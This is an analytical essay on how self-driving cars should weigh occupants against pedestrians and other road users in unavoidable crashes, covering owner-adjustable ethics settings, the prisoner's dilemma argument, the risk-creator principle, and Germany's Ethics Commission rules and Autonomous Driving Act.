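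Leben would answer that people behind a thick veil of ignorance don't know that there are 100 people on one side and one on the other. But his algorithm needs a survival estimate for each person, so the car must already have the number of people on each side. He therefore has to explain why the person choosing the rule should ignore that number. He says that hiding the numbers gives everyone identical interests. Giving everyone an equal chance of being each person does that too, so hiding the numbers adds nothing to impartiality.

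Philosophers still dispute whether people behind the veil may use such information. Lara Buchak argues that they may, because it wouldn't make them less impartial. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* replies that, for some of the principles they have to consider, they could not plausibly have the information. That may well be true for a whole society's institutions, but it is less convincing for a collision, where a camera can count the pedestrians, though imperfectly.

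Nyholm objects more generally, to both the equal-chance version and Leben's, that moral arguments shouldn't begin by setting moral values aside and asking what self-interested people would choose. After a crash, people will want to know what moral value justified it, and telling a widow that she would have agreed to it behind a veil is a poor answer. This objection has some merit, but the veil isn't free of moral values. It hides people's identities because of a moral judgement that no one's life should count for more because of who they are or where they were sitting, and a manufacturer could give the widow that reason directly.

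### Who would get the safer cars

Berkey defends a similar rule on grounds of fairness. He argues that the risks of the road should fall as equally as possible on everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason for them not to. He counts reducing deaths and injuries as such a reason, so he would never make some people less safe just to make everyone's risk equal.

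He thinks the two aims rarely conflict, because he looks at people's risks before anyone knows who will be in which crash. A rule that minimises harm will protect a driver in some situations and endanger them in others, so over time it tends to spread the risk evenly. There are exceptions, such as a commuter who drives a cliff road only in the direction where minimising harm usually puts the driver at greater risk.

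Occupant priority would spread the risk much less evenly. Berkey expects self-driving cars to be a luxury at first, while people with less money keep driving ordinary ones. If self-driving cars systematically protected their occupants, people in ordinary cars would bear more of the harm when the two collide. He imagines self-driving cars that have 70% fewer accidents, but when they collide with ordinary cars, the people in the ordinary cars die five times as often as those in the self-driving ones. He thinks this gap is objectionable if the software is its main cause and a different setting would have narrowed it without adding to the total harm, and more so if one group has six-figure incomes and the other earns less than average.

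His Cliffside Road case shows how unequal the risks in a single choice could be. A bus with a human driver and 30 passengers swerves around an animal into the path of a self-driving car with one occupant. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly try to swerve back, with a 90% chance of losing control and sending all 31 people over the cliff. If the car instead drives into the cliff wall, its occupant has a 10% risk of death and, if they survive, a 50% risk of serious injury. The bus then has a 99% chance of continuing safely.

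Berkey gives no risk to the occupant from staying in lane, so take it as zero, and assume the worst about the remaining 1%, that everyone on the bus dies. Counting only deaths, the scores are:

- stay in lane: 0.90 × 31 = 27.9
- drive into the wall: 0.01 × 31 + 0.10*w* = 0.31 + 0.10*w*

At equal weight, hitting the wall scores 0.41 and staying in lane scores 27.9. The car stays in its lane only if 0.10*w* is greater than 27.59, which means *w* must be above about 276. This figure is too high because it leaves out the occupant's injuries, but not by enough to matter. Even if a serious injury counted as much as a death, the occupant's expected harm would be 0.55 and the break-even weight about 50. Under Leben's rule the car would also hit the wall, since a 10% risk for one person is better than a 90% risk for 31.

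Cliffside Road is a strong argument against putting occupants first regardless of the harm to others. It gives almost no reason to reject mild priority, because a car with *w* = 2, or even *w* = 20, would also drive into the wall. To argue against mild priority, Berkey has to rely on the many smaller conflicts in which a weight of 2 would change what the car does, and on who would be in the other vehicle.

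The argument from wealth also depends on who uses the cars. Berkey says that if self-driving cars cost no more than ordinary ones, their users would have a legitimate claim to some priority over people who chose to drive ordinary cars, which are more dangerous. Robotaxis could bring that about if rides were cheap, though he expects that for a while they will cost more than running one's own car. The argument reverses for a self-driving city bus, because many of its passengers can't afford a car and concern for the less well-off would favour them. So fairness between rich and poor is a reason against occupant priority in expensive private cars during the changeover and a weaker one later, while the argument from total harm applies whatever people's incomes are.

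Berkey concludes that no firm may be the first to sell cars that give their occupants priority, but that once one does, others may probably follow. This depends on his prediction that most buyers would go to the firm that offered it first. If some customers stayed with a firm that held out, its restraint would still save lives, and it would have a weaker excuse for following than he allows. He doesn't expect many firms to hold out. He says the law would ideally require cars to minimise harm, at least roughly. Other writers defend a mandatory setting by arguing that everyone is less safe when each owner chooses the setting that is safest for themselves.

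### Are people interchangeable?

Rawls objected that utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare, ignores that people are separate. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person gets the benefit. An occupant who dies when the car swerves into a barrier to avoid a pedestrian gets nothing from the pedestrian's survival. On this objection, adding their risks together treats them as parts of one person.

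The reply is that engineers set the weight long before anyone knows who will be in the car and who will be on foot. For someone equally likely to be the pedestrian or the occupant, the rule to swerve in version one cuts their own risk from about 10% to 2.5%. That person is comparing two prospects for themselves, and nobody has yet lost anything for another person's benefit. For the same reason, the rule implies only that each life is an equally strong reason for the car to avoid a path, not that one life can replace another.

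Reasoning from behind the veil works well for dividing up the ordinary risks of traffic, but it would also justify much worse things. In the organ case, someone with an equal chance of being the healthy person or any of the five patients would let the doctor kill the healthy person, because that cuts their risk of death from five in six to one in six. A car that mounts the pavement to save its five passengers, killing a person who was in no danger, looks uncomfortably similar. German rules for automated driving forbid offsetting one victim against another in such cases.

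A defender of equal weight can accept a separate rule against steering at people who were not in danger, and weigh everyone equally when choosing among the remaining paths. Engineers can also limit how much risk one person bears for the sake of a lower total. Geisslinger and colleagues add an equality term to their planner because minimising total risk alone could expose some people to exceptionally high risks.

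### People who never ride in cars

The veil gives everyone an equal chance of being the occupant, but real people's chances differ widely. Suppose a person is inside the car in a share *p* of their lifetime encounters with self-driving cars and outside it in the rest. If each encounter involves one occupant and one outsider, the best weight for that person is *p* / (1 − *p*). This is 1 for someone who is inside half the time, 9 for someone who is inside nine times out of ten, and 0 for someone who never rides. In version one of the barrier case, anyone who is the occupant in more than about 80% of their encounters does better if the car brakes. In version two, anyone who is the occupant in less than about 40% does better if it swerves.

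So some people wouldn't choose equal weight out of self-interest. The argument still holds, because behind the veil people also don't know how often they ride. Someone choosing the rule could be a daily commuter or could never have been in a car, and has to allow for both. Averaging everyone's lifetime risk again gives total deaths divided by the number of people, which equal weight minimises.

The average doesn't show that someone who never rides bears some of the danger from cars without getting any of the transport. Berkey thinks this matters. Pedestrians put no one else at risk just by using the road, and cyclists create relatively little risk, but anyone who travels by car exposes others to a risk of serious injury or death. He finds it plausible that people who introduce such a risk for their own benefit should bear more of it. If so, it may be wrong for a car to swerve into a single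 pedestrian even when that is the only way to protect several occupants. His case for equal treatment is therefore mainly about people in different vehicles. He leans towards outsider priority when the choice is between a car's occupants and someone on foot.

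## Should owners choose the setting themselves?

People who accept all the arguments so far can still disagree about the right occupant weight, and the people who ride in the cars will probably disagree more. One response is to let each owner choose the weight. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control that would allow this.

### A dial from altruist to egoist

The simplest version has three positions. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it always does the reverse. In impartial mode it minimises deaths, and if the numbers are equal it follows a default or chooses at random. The passenger could change the setting between trips, for example when a child is on board.

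Because real crashes are uncertain, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. Its position, *x*, runs from 0 to 1 and gives the importance of the passenger's life, while 1 − *x* gives the importance of anyone else's. The occupant weight is the ratio of the two:

*w* = *x* / (1 − *x*)

A knob at 0.5 therefore gives the passenger and people outside equal weight, and a knob at 0.6 means *w* = 1.5. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing someone outside. At 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car chooses the lower score and swerves. If the outsider's risk is only 70%, staying on course scores 0.28, so the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve.

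In the barrier case, an owner would have to turn the knob above about 0.80 to make the car brake in version one, and below about 0.40 to make it swerve in version two. Any setting in between gives the same result as equal weight. Small turns have a much larger effect near the egoist end. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises *w* from 9 to 99, while going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it only from 1 to 1.5. At 99, the car would drive into a pedestrian who is certain to die rather than accept a 2% risk to its passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept such behaviour, and they leave it to each legal system to decide how selfish a setting to allow.

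The main purpose of the knob is to change who is responsible. In many countries a driver who kills someone to save their own life can plead necessity. This defence covers people who do harm to escape a serious danger that they didn't cause and couldn't otherwise avoid, as long as the harm is proportionate. A programmer can't easily use it, because they are in no danger. With a knob, the person who chooses is also the person who might die, so Contissa and colleagues think the defence could protect them from criminal punishment. They might still have to pay compensation, and their insurer would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting. The manufacturer would take on no new liability unless the knob allowed illegal settings.

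This argument has a weak point. Necessity excuses people who act in the face of a present danger, and someone turning a knob in their garage isn't facing one. Contissa and colleagues answer that the passenger anticipated the danger when choosing the setting. But they treat advance choice differently when the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by and its passenger is safe. A human driver might be justified in staying on course, on the grounds that letting people die is less bad than killing. Contissa and colleagues deny the knob's user that excuse because the user decided beforehand. It is hard to see why deciding beforehand should rule out this excuse but not necessity.

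### A menu of ethical theories

*Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) proposes a menu instead of a dial. It lists eight concerns, defined by harm to self and harm to others, such as "do not harm passengers" and "harm the least possible number of people". Each of six ethical theories has its own ranking of these concerns, and the user picks a theory on the car's screen. When no safe manoeuvre is left, the car checks the remaining manoeuvres against the user's choice and against legal limits stored in its memory.

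The table gives each theory's leading concerns, and what they imply when one adult occupant or one pedestrian is certain to die.

| Setting | Leading concerns, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical egoism | passengers, then people outside | protects the occupant |
| Altruism | people outside, then passengers | protects the pedestrian |
| Kantian | people outside, then fewest people harmed | protects the pedestrian |
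| Deontological | people outside and any children or incapacitated people in the car, then fewest people harmed | protects the pedestrian |
| Utilitarianism | fewest people harmed, then least damage to people | tie |
| Distributive justice | least damage to people, then fewest people harmed | tie |

In the simplest dilemma, the six theories produce only two behaviours and a tie. The concerns also leave out probability, so unless engineers add a threshold for what counts as harm, the car can't distinguish version one of the barrier case, where the barrier is fairly safe, from version two, where it is not.

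The egoist setting is also much weaker than it sounds. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues allow it only when there are as many people outside the car as inside, because they hold that one life can't outweigh two. When the deaths are certain, it therefore does little more than break ties in the occupant's favour. Even setting the knob to 0.7 would favour the occupant more, since *w* would be about 2.3 and the car would let two people die to save its one passenger.

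### The case from autonomy

The philosopher Jason Millar gives the best-known argument for letting users decide, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). He imagines a car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar regards this as an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and compares it to medical care, where doctors don't decide for a patient whether to have chemotherapy or resuscitation. He thinks designers who fix the car's response are guilty of "paternalism by design". He accepts that a car can't ask about everything, and would reserve the choice for matters serious enough to need consent.

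The comparison with medicine supports only half of the possible settings. A patient may refuse treatment and die, and in the same way an elderly passenger may decide that the car should always spare a child. But no patient may decide that someone else should die in their place, and the child in the tunnel, who has as much at stake as the passenger, hasn't been asked. Respect for autonomy is therefore a good reason to let people give their own lives a weight below 1, but a poor reason to let them choose one above it. Even a weight below 1 needs some care when there are several people in the car, because one passenger shouldn't choose to sacrifice the others.

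Public opinion is split on who should choose the setting. The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners* reports a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted the user to choose, while 45% preferred either lawmakers (33%) or the carmaker (12%).

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) warns that users of machines with ethics settings may rely on the default. If most car owners did, the manufacturer would still be choosing the setting for them while appearing to have left the decision to them.

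### Lin's objections

Lin called adjustable settings "a terrible idea" in the title of a 2014 article for *Wired*. One of his objections is that the settings don't remove the manufacturer's responsibility. A victim could blame the manufacturer for writing a program that made them a target and for letting the owner switch it on. Contissa and colleagues partly concede this. Citing Lin, they say a manufacturer would be liable for a knob that permitted illegal choices.

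Another objection is that a setting replaces a reaction with a decision made in advance. Lin argues in his later chapter that a programmer who knowingly writes a rule that leads to deaths could be accused of premeditated homicide. A knob would expose the owner to the same accusation. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues reply that neither the user nor the programmer expects any particular accident, and that the user can't cause one because they never drive. This is a fair answer to a charge of murder, but it doesn't show that the choice is innocent, since someone who sets *w* to 99 has already decided what should happen to anyone in the way.

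Passengers can give consent without choosing the setting themselves. A company could tell customers clearly how its cars behave and let them decide whether to ride. This would address a concern of Lin's that might seem to favour the knob. He thinks it may be noble to drive off a cliff to spare a school bus, but that a machine shouldn't make this sacrifice for a passenger who never knew it was possible. Lin asks companies to be open in this way, and according to The Conversation he wants carmakers to write a code of conduct, with government rules if the code proves inadequate.

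### The prisoner's dilemma

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) argue that owners would be worse off if they could all choose for themselves. They think free choice would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. In the following example with two owners, A and B, the invented figures are each owner's yearly risk of death per 100,000.

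| | B chooses equal weight | B chooses occupant priority |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses equal weight | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 7, B: 3 |
| A chooses occupant priority | A: 3, B: 7 | A: 6, B: 6 |

If B chooses equal weight, A can cut their own risk from 4 to 3 by choosing priority. If B chooses priority, A can cut it from 7 to 6 by doing the same. A therefore gains by choosing priority in either case, and so does B. Both end up with a risk of 6, when both could have had a risk of 4. Neither can lower their risk alone, because an owner who switches back to equal weight faces a risk of 7.

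Gogoll and Müller's own example has three people in two cars. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) gives the result as 1.5 expected deaths with selfish settings and 1 with a mandatory setting that minimises harm. These totals follow if one car carries two people and the other carries one, everyone in one of the cars must die, and each car is equally likely to decide who dies. Selfish settings then kill one person half the time and two people the other half, while the mandatory setting always kills the person travelling alone. Someone who doesn't know which seat they will have faces a 50% risk of death with selfish settings and a 33% risk with the mandatory one.

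They propose that the government require the same setting in every car. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes their rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" He agrees that selfish settings would increase deaths but objects that a mandatory setting lets the state make a moral decision on each person's behalf. That is true, but the state already limits how fast people may drive past a school, and when one person's choice endangers another, someone's preference has to give way.

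### What the payoffs assume

One robust result of the model is that equal weight minimises expected deaths, so raising *w* from there can never reduce the total. In the two-owner example, each switch to priority lowers that owner's risk by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so the total rises from 8 to 10 after the first switch and to 12 after the second.

The size of the effect is much less certain. A rise from 4 to 6 would mean that the setting alone increased deaths by half, which is implausible if dilemma cases are rare. If the figures were 4 and 4.002, the logic would be the same, but owners would have very little temptation to choose the selfish setting, and many wouldn't bother to change the default. Gogoll and Müller's example also depends on the cars carrying different numbers of people. With one person in each, both rules lead to one death. A selfish setting then adds deaths only where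 the risks are unequal, as in version one of the barrier case.

The model also assumes that owners care only about themselves. An owner in the example who gave the other's risk more than a third of the weight of their own would keep the equal-weight setting, and some people may well care that much. Most Japanese respondents in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in Japan and the UK, preferred cars that put pedestrians first, whereas *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) describes a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect their occupants at all costs. The survey also found that any single mandatory setting put off some potential buyers, so letting owners choose might save lives by getting more people to use the cars.

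The most serious problem is that pedestrians bear some of the risk but have no setting to choose. Suppose that a switch to priority still lowers the owner's risk by 1 and raises other people's by 3, but that only 0.5 of this increase falls on the other owner and 2.5 falls on pedestrians. If both owners switch, each owner's risk falls from 4 to 3.5 (4 − 1 + 0.5), while pedestrians' combined risk rises by 5. The owners are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because both gain from switching, at the pedestrians' expense.

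With these numbers, free choice leaves owners worse off only if more than a third of the added harm falls on other owners. This is likely on a motorway but much less likely in a city centre. Owners might also agree to rules that protect them from one another but don't protect pedestrians. Gogoll and Müller's argument from self-interest is therefore strong for collisions between cars. To justify protecting pedestrians, it must also appeal to the veil of ignorance or to fairness, unless the owners themselves walk a great deal.

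Governments could also charge owners for selfish settings, which would have the same effect as the higher insurance premiums that Contissa and colleagues expect. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the switch to priority in the original example is worth $100 a year to the owner and costs the other owner $300. A charge of $300 would deter anyone who valued their own safety at the usual rate. But it would also let rich people buy priority over poor people, which Berkey objects to. A legal limit on the knob would avoid that, but in a prisoner's dilemma every selfish owner would turn the knob up to the limit, so a maximum weight of 2 would become the normal weight. A knob that ran only from altruist to impartial would have neither problem.

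### Heavier cars as a precedent

Car buyers already make a similar choice when they choose a vehicle's size. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) used police records of collisions in eight American states to measure how the weight of one vehicle affects deaths in the other. The study held the struck vehicle's weight constant and isolated the effect in three ways, since people who buy heavy vehicles may also drive differently. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) heavier raised the risk of death by 40% to 50%. The study estimated the cost to other people at up to $136 billion a year, equivalent to a petrol tax of 97 cents a gallon.

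In an earlier study of the "arms race" on American roads, Michelle White (2004) found that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved other people. Someone who knew this and bought a large vehicle purely for safety would be acting as if their own life were worth more than four times a stranger's.

More recent research suggests that the trade-off gets worse as vehicles get heavier. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported in 2025 that extra weight protects the occupants of light vehicles considerably but does almost nothing for those in vehicles already heavier than average. Similarly, raising the occupant weight helps occupants less when it is already high. An owner who raises *w* from 50 to 99 changes only the decisions in which preventing each death inside the car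 would cause between 50 and 99 deaths outside it.

For pedestrians, the shape of a vehicle matters more than its mass. A pedestrian is so much lighter than any car that raising the car's mass from 1,600 kg to 2,400 kg adds less than 1 km/h to the change in the pedestrian's speed in a 50 km/h impact. A tall, blunt front does more damage because it strikes the chest or head and tends to push people down instead of onto the bonnet. Justin Tyndall (2024) estimated from American crash records that an extra 10 cm of front-end height raises a struck pedestrian's risk of death by 22%. Robinson and colleagues (2025) combined 24 studies in a review for the journal *Injury Prevention* and found that the odds of death were 44% higher for pedestrians and cyclists hit by an SUV or similar vehicle than for those hit by an ordinary car, and 82% higher for children. They estimated that replacing all SUVs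 with ordinary cars would prevent about 17% of pedestrian and cyclist deaths in car crashes in the United States and 8% in Europe.

This is good evidence that many people will buy vehicles that endanger others, and that governments will let them, but weaker evidence about how they would set a knob. People buy SUVs for space, towing or looks, and often don't know about the added danger to others, whereas a setting labelled "egoist" is hard to misunderstand. Some buyers might be ashamed to choose it. On the other hand, turning a knob is free, while the higher cost of buying and running a heavy vehicle deters some people.

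Races in vehicle weight and in occupant priority also end differently. If two 1,500 kg cars collide head-on at 50 km/h each, both change speed by 50 km/h. If one owner moves up to a 2,000 kg car, that car's change falls to about 43 km/h and the other's rises to 57. If both move up, both changes return to 50 km/h and both owners pay more for fuel. The extra weight cancels out, but two cars set to occupant priority both keep passing up the manoeuvres that would have hurt the fewest people. Software is far easier to correct, though. A government that wanted lighter vehicles would have to wait many years for people to replace the old ones, while a manufacturer could reset the priority given to occupants across a whole fleet with one update.

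## Should those who bring the risk bear more of it, and what the law says

When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian may well die, while the people in the car seldom get hurt. Berkey saw this as a reason for car users to bear more of the danger from cars than people on foot do. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argued similarly in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2021) that people become to some degree liable to harm when they freely do something that foreseeably endangers others and had a reasonable alternative. Being liable means having a weaker claim than a bystander to be spared the harm. Choosing to travel in a self-driving car usually meets these conditions, so other things being equal, the car should shift risk from bystanders to its users.

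The idea is familiar outside traffic. Suppose a man lights a bonfire in a dry summer and the wind carries it towards the house next door, where someone is asleep. He can try to beat the fire back, which would be about as dangerous for him as running away would be for the sleeper. Most people would say that he has to try, because he lit the fire for his own enjoyment and the sleeper did nothing to cause the danger. Few would demand the same of a passer-by.

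Who should bear more of the risk depends on how much danger each person brings to others, and a pedestrian brings very little. Causation alone doesn't settle this, because the collision wouldn't have happened if the pedestrian had stayed at home either. The car's occupant also benefits from the journey, but this is a weaker argument than it seems, because people who never ride in cars still eat food delivered by lorry and may one day need an ambulance.

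People who give up driving raise a harder problem. Suppose a commuter replaces an ordinary car with a self-driving one that is half as dangerous to pedestrians. The commuter could steer the old car to save themselves, but the new one gives up some of their protection for other people's sake. Kauppinen's principle can treat the commuter as less liable than before, but it still has the odd result that only the safer car requires them to give up protection. If enough commuters kept their old cars for this reason, pedestrians would be worse off too.

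### How much the argument changes in version two

In version two of the barrier case, hitting the barrier has a 30% chance of killing the occupant, while braking has a 20% chance of killing the pedestrian. The car swerves into the barrier only if *w* is below about 0.67, so anyone who thinks it should swerve has to value the occupant's life at no more than about two-thirds of the pedestrian's. If a whole fleet swerved in such cases, about three occupants would die for every two pedestrians saved.

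Whether that is too much to ask depends on how much liability comes with riding in a car. Many people would want the man with the bonfire to accept a 30% risk to spare his neighbour a 20% one, because lighting a fire in a drought is reckless. But taking a robotaxi to work is ordinary and lawful, and it may be the least dangerous way to make the trip by road. So the argument seems strong enough to decide cases where the two risks are about equal, and perhaps to support a weight a little below 1, but not obviously one below 0.67. It also doesn't provide a way to calculate the weight.

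Absolute outsider priority doesn't follow from it at all, because someone who has a weaker claim to be spared still has a claim.

### Who chose, and who brought the risk

The argument depends on occupants having had an alternative, and some had none. A main attraction of self-driving cars is that they can carry people who are unable to drive. A blind passenger going to hospital in a district with no buses has not freely chosen a dangerous activity in the same sense as someone who could have cycled. If a government made self-driving cars compulsory, hardly anyone in them would have chosen their risk, and the argument would be much weaker. Engineers can't know why each passenger will be travelling, so in practice they would have to set *w* for the typical occupant and accept that it is unfair to some others.

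With a robotaxi, it is also unclear who brings the risk. German law has long required a car's keeper to compensate people the car injures, even if nobody drove badly. This looks like the risk-creator argument applied to money. But the keeper of a robotaxi is the company that operates it, which can insure itself and pass the cost on to all its customers through slightly higher fares. A passenger who faces a 30% risk of death at the barrier can't share that risk with anyone. Supporters of the argument have to rely on the fact that the passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, because the passenger neither owns nor controls the car.

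Children on board did not choose to create the risk. A rule could give them a weight of 1 and their parents a lower weight, but the planner would then have to treat people differently by age, which German and EU law forbid. Giving every occupant the same low weight is no better, because in version two a car carrying only a six-year-old would swerve at *w* = 0.5, although the child is no more responsible for the danger than the pedestrian is.

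Careless pedestrians raise the opposite difficulty. If the pedestrian in the barrier case stepped out against a red light while looking at a phone, they did more to cause the danger than an occupant sitting in the back, and on Kauppinen's principle they would be liable too. Courts can spend months finding out what happened before they reduce compensation for shared fault, but a planner would have to judge fault from camera images in a fraction of a second. It would also have to allow for facts that are hard to see from outside, such as a child's age. German law doesn't hold children under ten responsible for accidents with motor vehicles unless they acted on purpose. It would be more sensible for a planner to ignore fault altogether, although some occupants will then bear extra risk for people who were much more to blame.

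When the outsiders are in another car, the argument gives little reason to favour them. They too chose to travel in a heavy machine and benefit from it, and if one of them is driving, they probably bring more risk to the road than the occupants of the self-driving car do. Between two cars, then, the weight should be about 1. A motorcyclist falls in between, because motorcycles are a real danger to pedestrians but very little danger to people in cars. A single occupant weight can't express these differences, so engineers would need a separate weight for each kind of road user, perhaps 1 for people in cars, 1.2 for motorcyclists and 1.5 for pedestrians. Those weights would also apply when the car had to choose between two outsiders, so a pedestrian would count for more than a stranger in a van.

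### Rule 9 of the German Ethics Commission

The German government took up part of this argument in September 2016, a few weeks before von Hugo's interview, when its transport minister set up a group of 14 experts under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a member of Daimler's board and Volkswagen's head of research. In June 2017 the group, called the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published twenty rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so it would rule out giving a car a penalty for wrecked bodywork if that penalty made the car brake towards a pedestrian.

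Rule 9 covers accidents the car can't avoid. It bans any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition, as well as offsetting victims against one another, but states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It ends with a version of the risk-creator argument, that people involved in generating "mobility risks" must not sacrifice those who are not.

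It is unclear whether the pedestrian in the barrier case counts as involved. Pedestrians create almost no risk for others, so a natural reading is that the rule protects them. But arguably anyone who steps into a road is taking part in traffic, and only someone away from it, such as on a café terrace, is uninvolved. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) suggests that all road users could be seen as one community that shares a danger, unlike the passengers of a hijacked plane and the crowd in the stadium it is heading for. German regulations also list "other road users" and "uninvolved third parties" separately. If the pedestrian is just another road user, the last sentence of Rule 9 doesn't apply to them, and the risk-creator argument protects far fewer people.

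The Ethics Commission also held that nobody may impose on a car's user a duty to sacrifice their own life, and that self-protection is therefore "not per se subordinate" to protecting innocent people. This seems to lead to a contradiction in version two. If the car swerves, it sacrifices the occupant, and if it brakes, someone involved in mobility risks sacrifices a pedestrian who may not be involved in them. The two statements are compatible only if "sacrifice" means steering a danger towards a person who would otherwise have escaped it, in which case braking in lane sacrifices nobody, even if the pedestrian dies.

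Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, seems to have read it this way. In *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, an interview with his university, the Technical University of Munich, he considers a car on a narrow road with a cliff face on one side and a sheer drop on the other. A child appears ahead, too close for the car to stop. Lütge says that programmers "cannot make the decision to sacrifice the driver", and that the car can only brake as hard as possible.

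This answer is fairly clear when the drop means certain death, but Lütge's principle doesn't define how much risk counts as a sacrifice. In version one, the occupant has a 95% chance of surviving the barrier. Few people would call that a sacrifice, and if the car didn't swerve, the pedestrian would be four times as likely to die as the occupant would have been. In version two, the chance is 30%, and "sacrifice" fits better. A permissible manoeuvre presumably becomes a sacrifice somewhere between these figures, but neither Lütge nor the commission gives a threshold.

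### The commission's disagreement about offsetting lives

The members could not agree on whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting several. They started from a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments.

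The Ethics Commission thought that programming a car might be different, because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the program. It compared the program to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. But it required the program to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Hardly any rule could literally meet this condition, because someone who rides every day and someone who never rides will not gain equally from equal weight or from any other setting. A weaker condition, that nobody should be at greater risk than before, would be easier to meet and would fit the vaccination example just as well.

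After making the comparison, the commission declined to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It added that the answer may be different if several lives are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many innocent people to save. It admitted it had not reached a consensus and asked for further studies. Kirchmair finds the passage confused, and it does read like a compromise between members who had different cases in mind. In the TUM interview, Lütge says the members agreed that reducing the number of casualties is justifiable. He adds that severity matters as well as numbers, so a car should graze several people rather than kill one.

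The disagreement leaves it unclear how a car should choose between its occupants and people outside it. Suppose a car with one occupant could save three pedestrians by hitting a wall, which would probably kill the occupant. The ban on imposed sacrifice supports braking, while general programming to reduce casualties supports hitting the wall.

### Why an excuse for drivers doesn't cover programmers

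Rule 8 notes that a human driver who killed someone in an emergency to save other lives would be acting unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. The distinction comes from German criminal law, which has two defences of necessity. Section 34 of the Criminal Code *justifies* an act, making it lawful, if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. For example, it would justify breaking a car window to rescue a child from the heat. On the prevailing German view, one life can't outweigh another, so Section 34 never justifies killing a bystander to stay alive.

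Section 35 *excuses* people who commit an unlawful act to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty from themselves, a relative or someone else close to them. The act remains unlawful, but the person is not held to blame, because ordinary people are not expected to be heroes. A driver who swerves into a pedestrian to escape an oncoming lorry might have this excuse.

German lawyers discussed such cases long before self-driving cars existed. Kirchmair describes a 1915 example from Josef Kohler, who imagined a driver who can't stop and will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Kohler thought the law should "certainly not" punish the driver. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and so kills three workers, and concluded that the official isn't culpable. Both were asking whether to punish one person after the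 event. Kirchmair warns against treating their answers as instructions for programming cars, since lawmakers have to set those rules in advance and for everyone.

Section 35 doesn't cover programmers, because they face no present danger themselves and are strangers to the people the car will protect. Under German law, a person who helps with an unlawful act can be guilty even if the person who commits it is excused. A company that builds a car to kill on its occupant's behalf looks more like the helper than like a frightened driver with an excuse.

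Section 35 also brings the risk-creator argument into criminal law, since it does not excuse people who could reasonably be expected to accept the danger, in particular because they caused it themselves. A driver who lost control while racing might therefore have to accept hitting the barrier. Merely being on the road is unlikely to count as causing the danger, which fits the earlier conclusion that ordinary travel creates only a little liability.

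More generally, excusing an act is different from permitting it. A court that excuses a driver accepts that the driver did something wrong but doesn't blame them for it. An authority that approved a program that gives the occupant priority would be declaring the same act acceptable in advance, for every car of that type. The state can therefore excuse the driver and refuse to approve the program without contradicting itself.

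According to the Ethics Commission, this doesn't make every death a crime by the manufacturer. It compares the situation to airbags, which occasionally kill people by going off wrongly. Such a death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it took every reasonable step to reduce the risk.

### From Rule 9 to the "Mercedes rule"

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned only some of these rules into law. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires self-driving cars to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

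- It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must take account of how important each is, and give human life the highest priority.
- If the unavoidable choice is between human lives, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

Parliament left out both the ban on offsetting victims and the sentence about people who are not involved. As Kirchmair notes, the Act neither forbids nor requires a car to hit one person instead of three.

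It also left open whether a car may favour its occupants. The transport ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, dealt with this a year later in its *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the decree that sets out how self-driving cars get permission to operate. If a car can avoid a collision that threatens its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, protecting the others must not rank below protecting the occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it was a response to von Hugo's remarks.

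The rule applies most clearly to a car that is under threat. If a lorry is sliding towards the car, and the car can escape only by driving at a cyclist, its software must not give the cyclist's life less weight than the occupant's. The rule applies less clearly to the barrier case, because the car is the threat to the pedestrian and its occupant is safe until it swerves.

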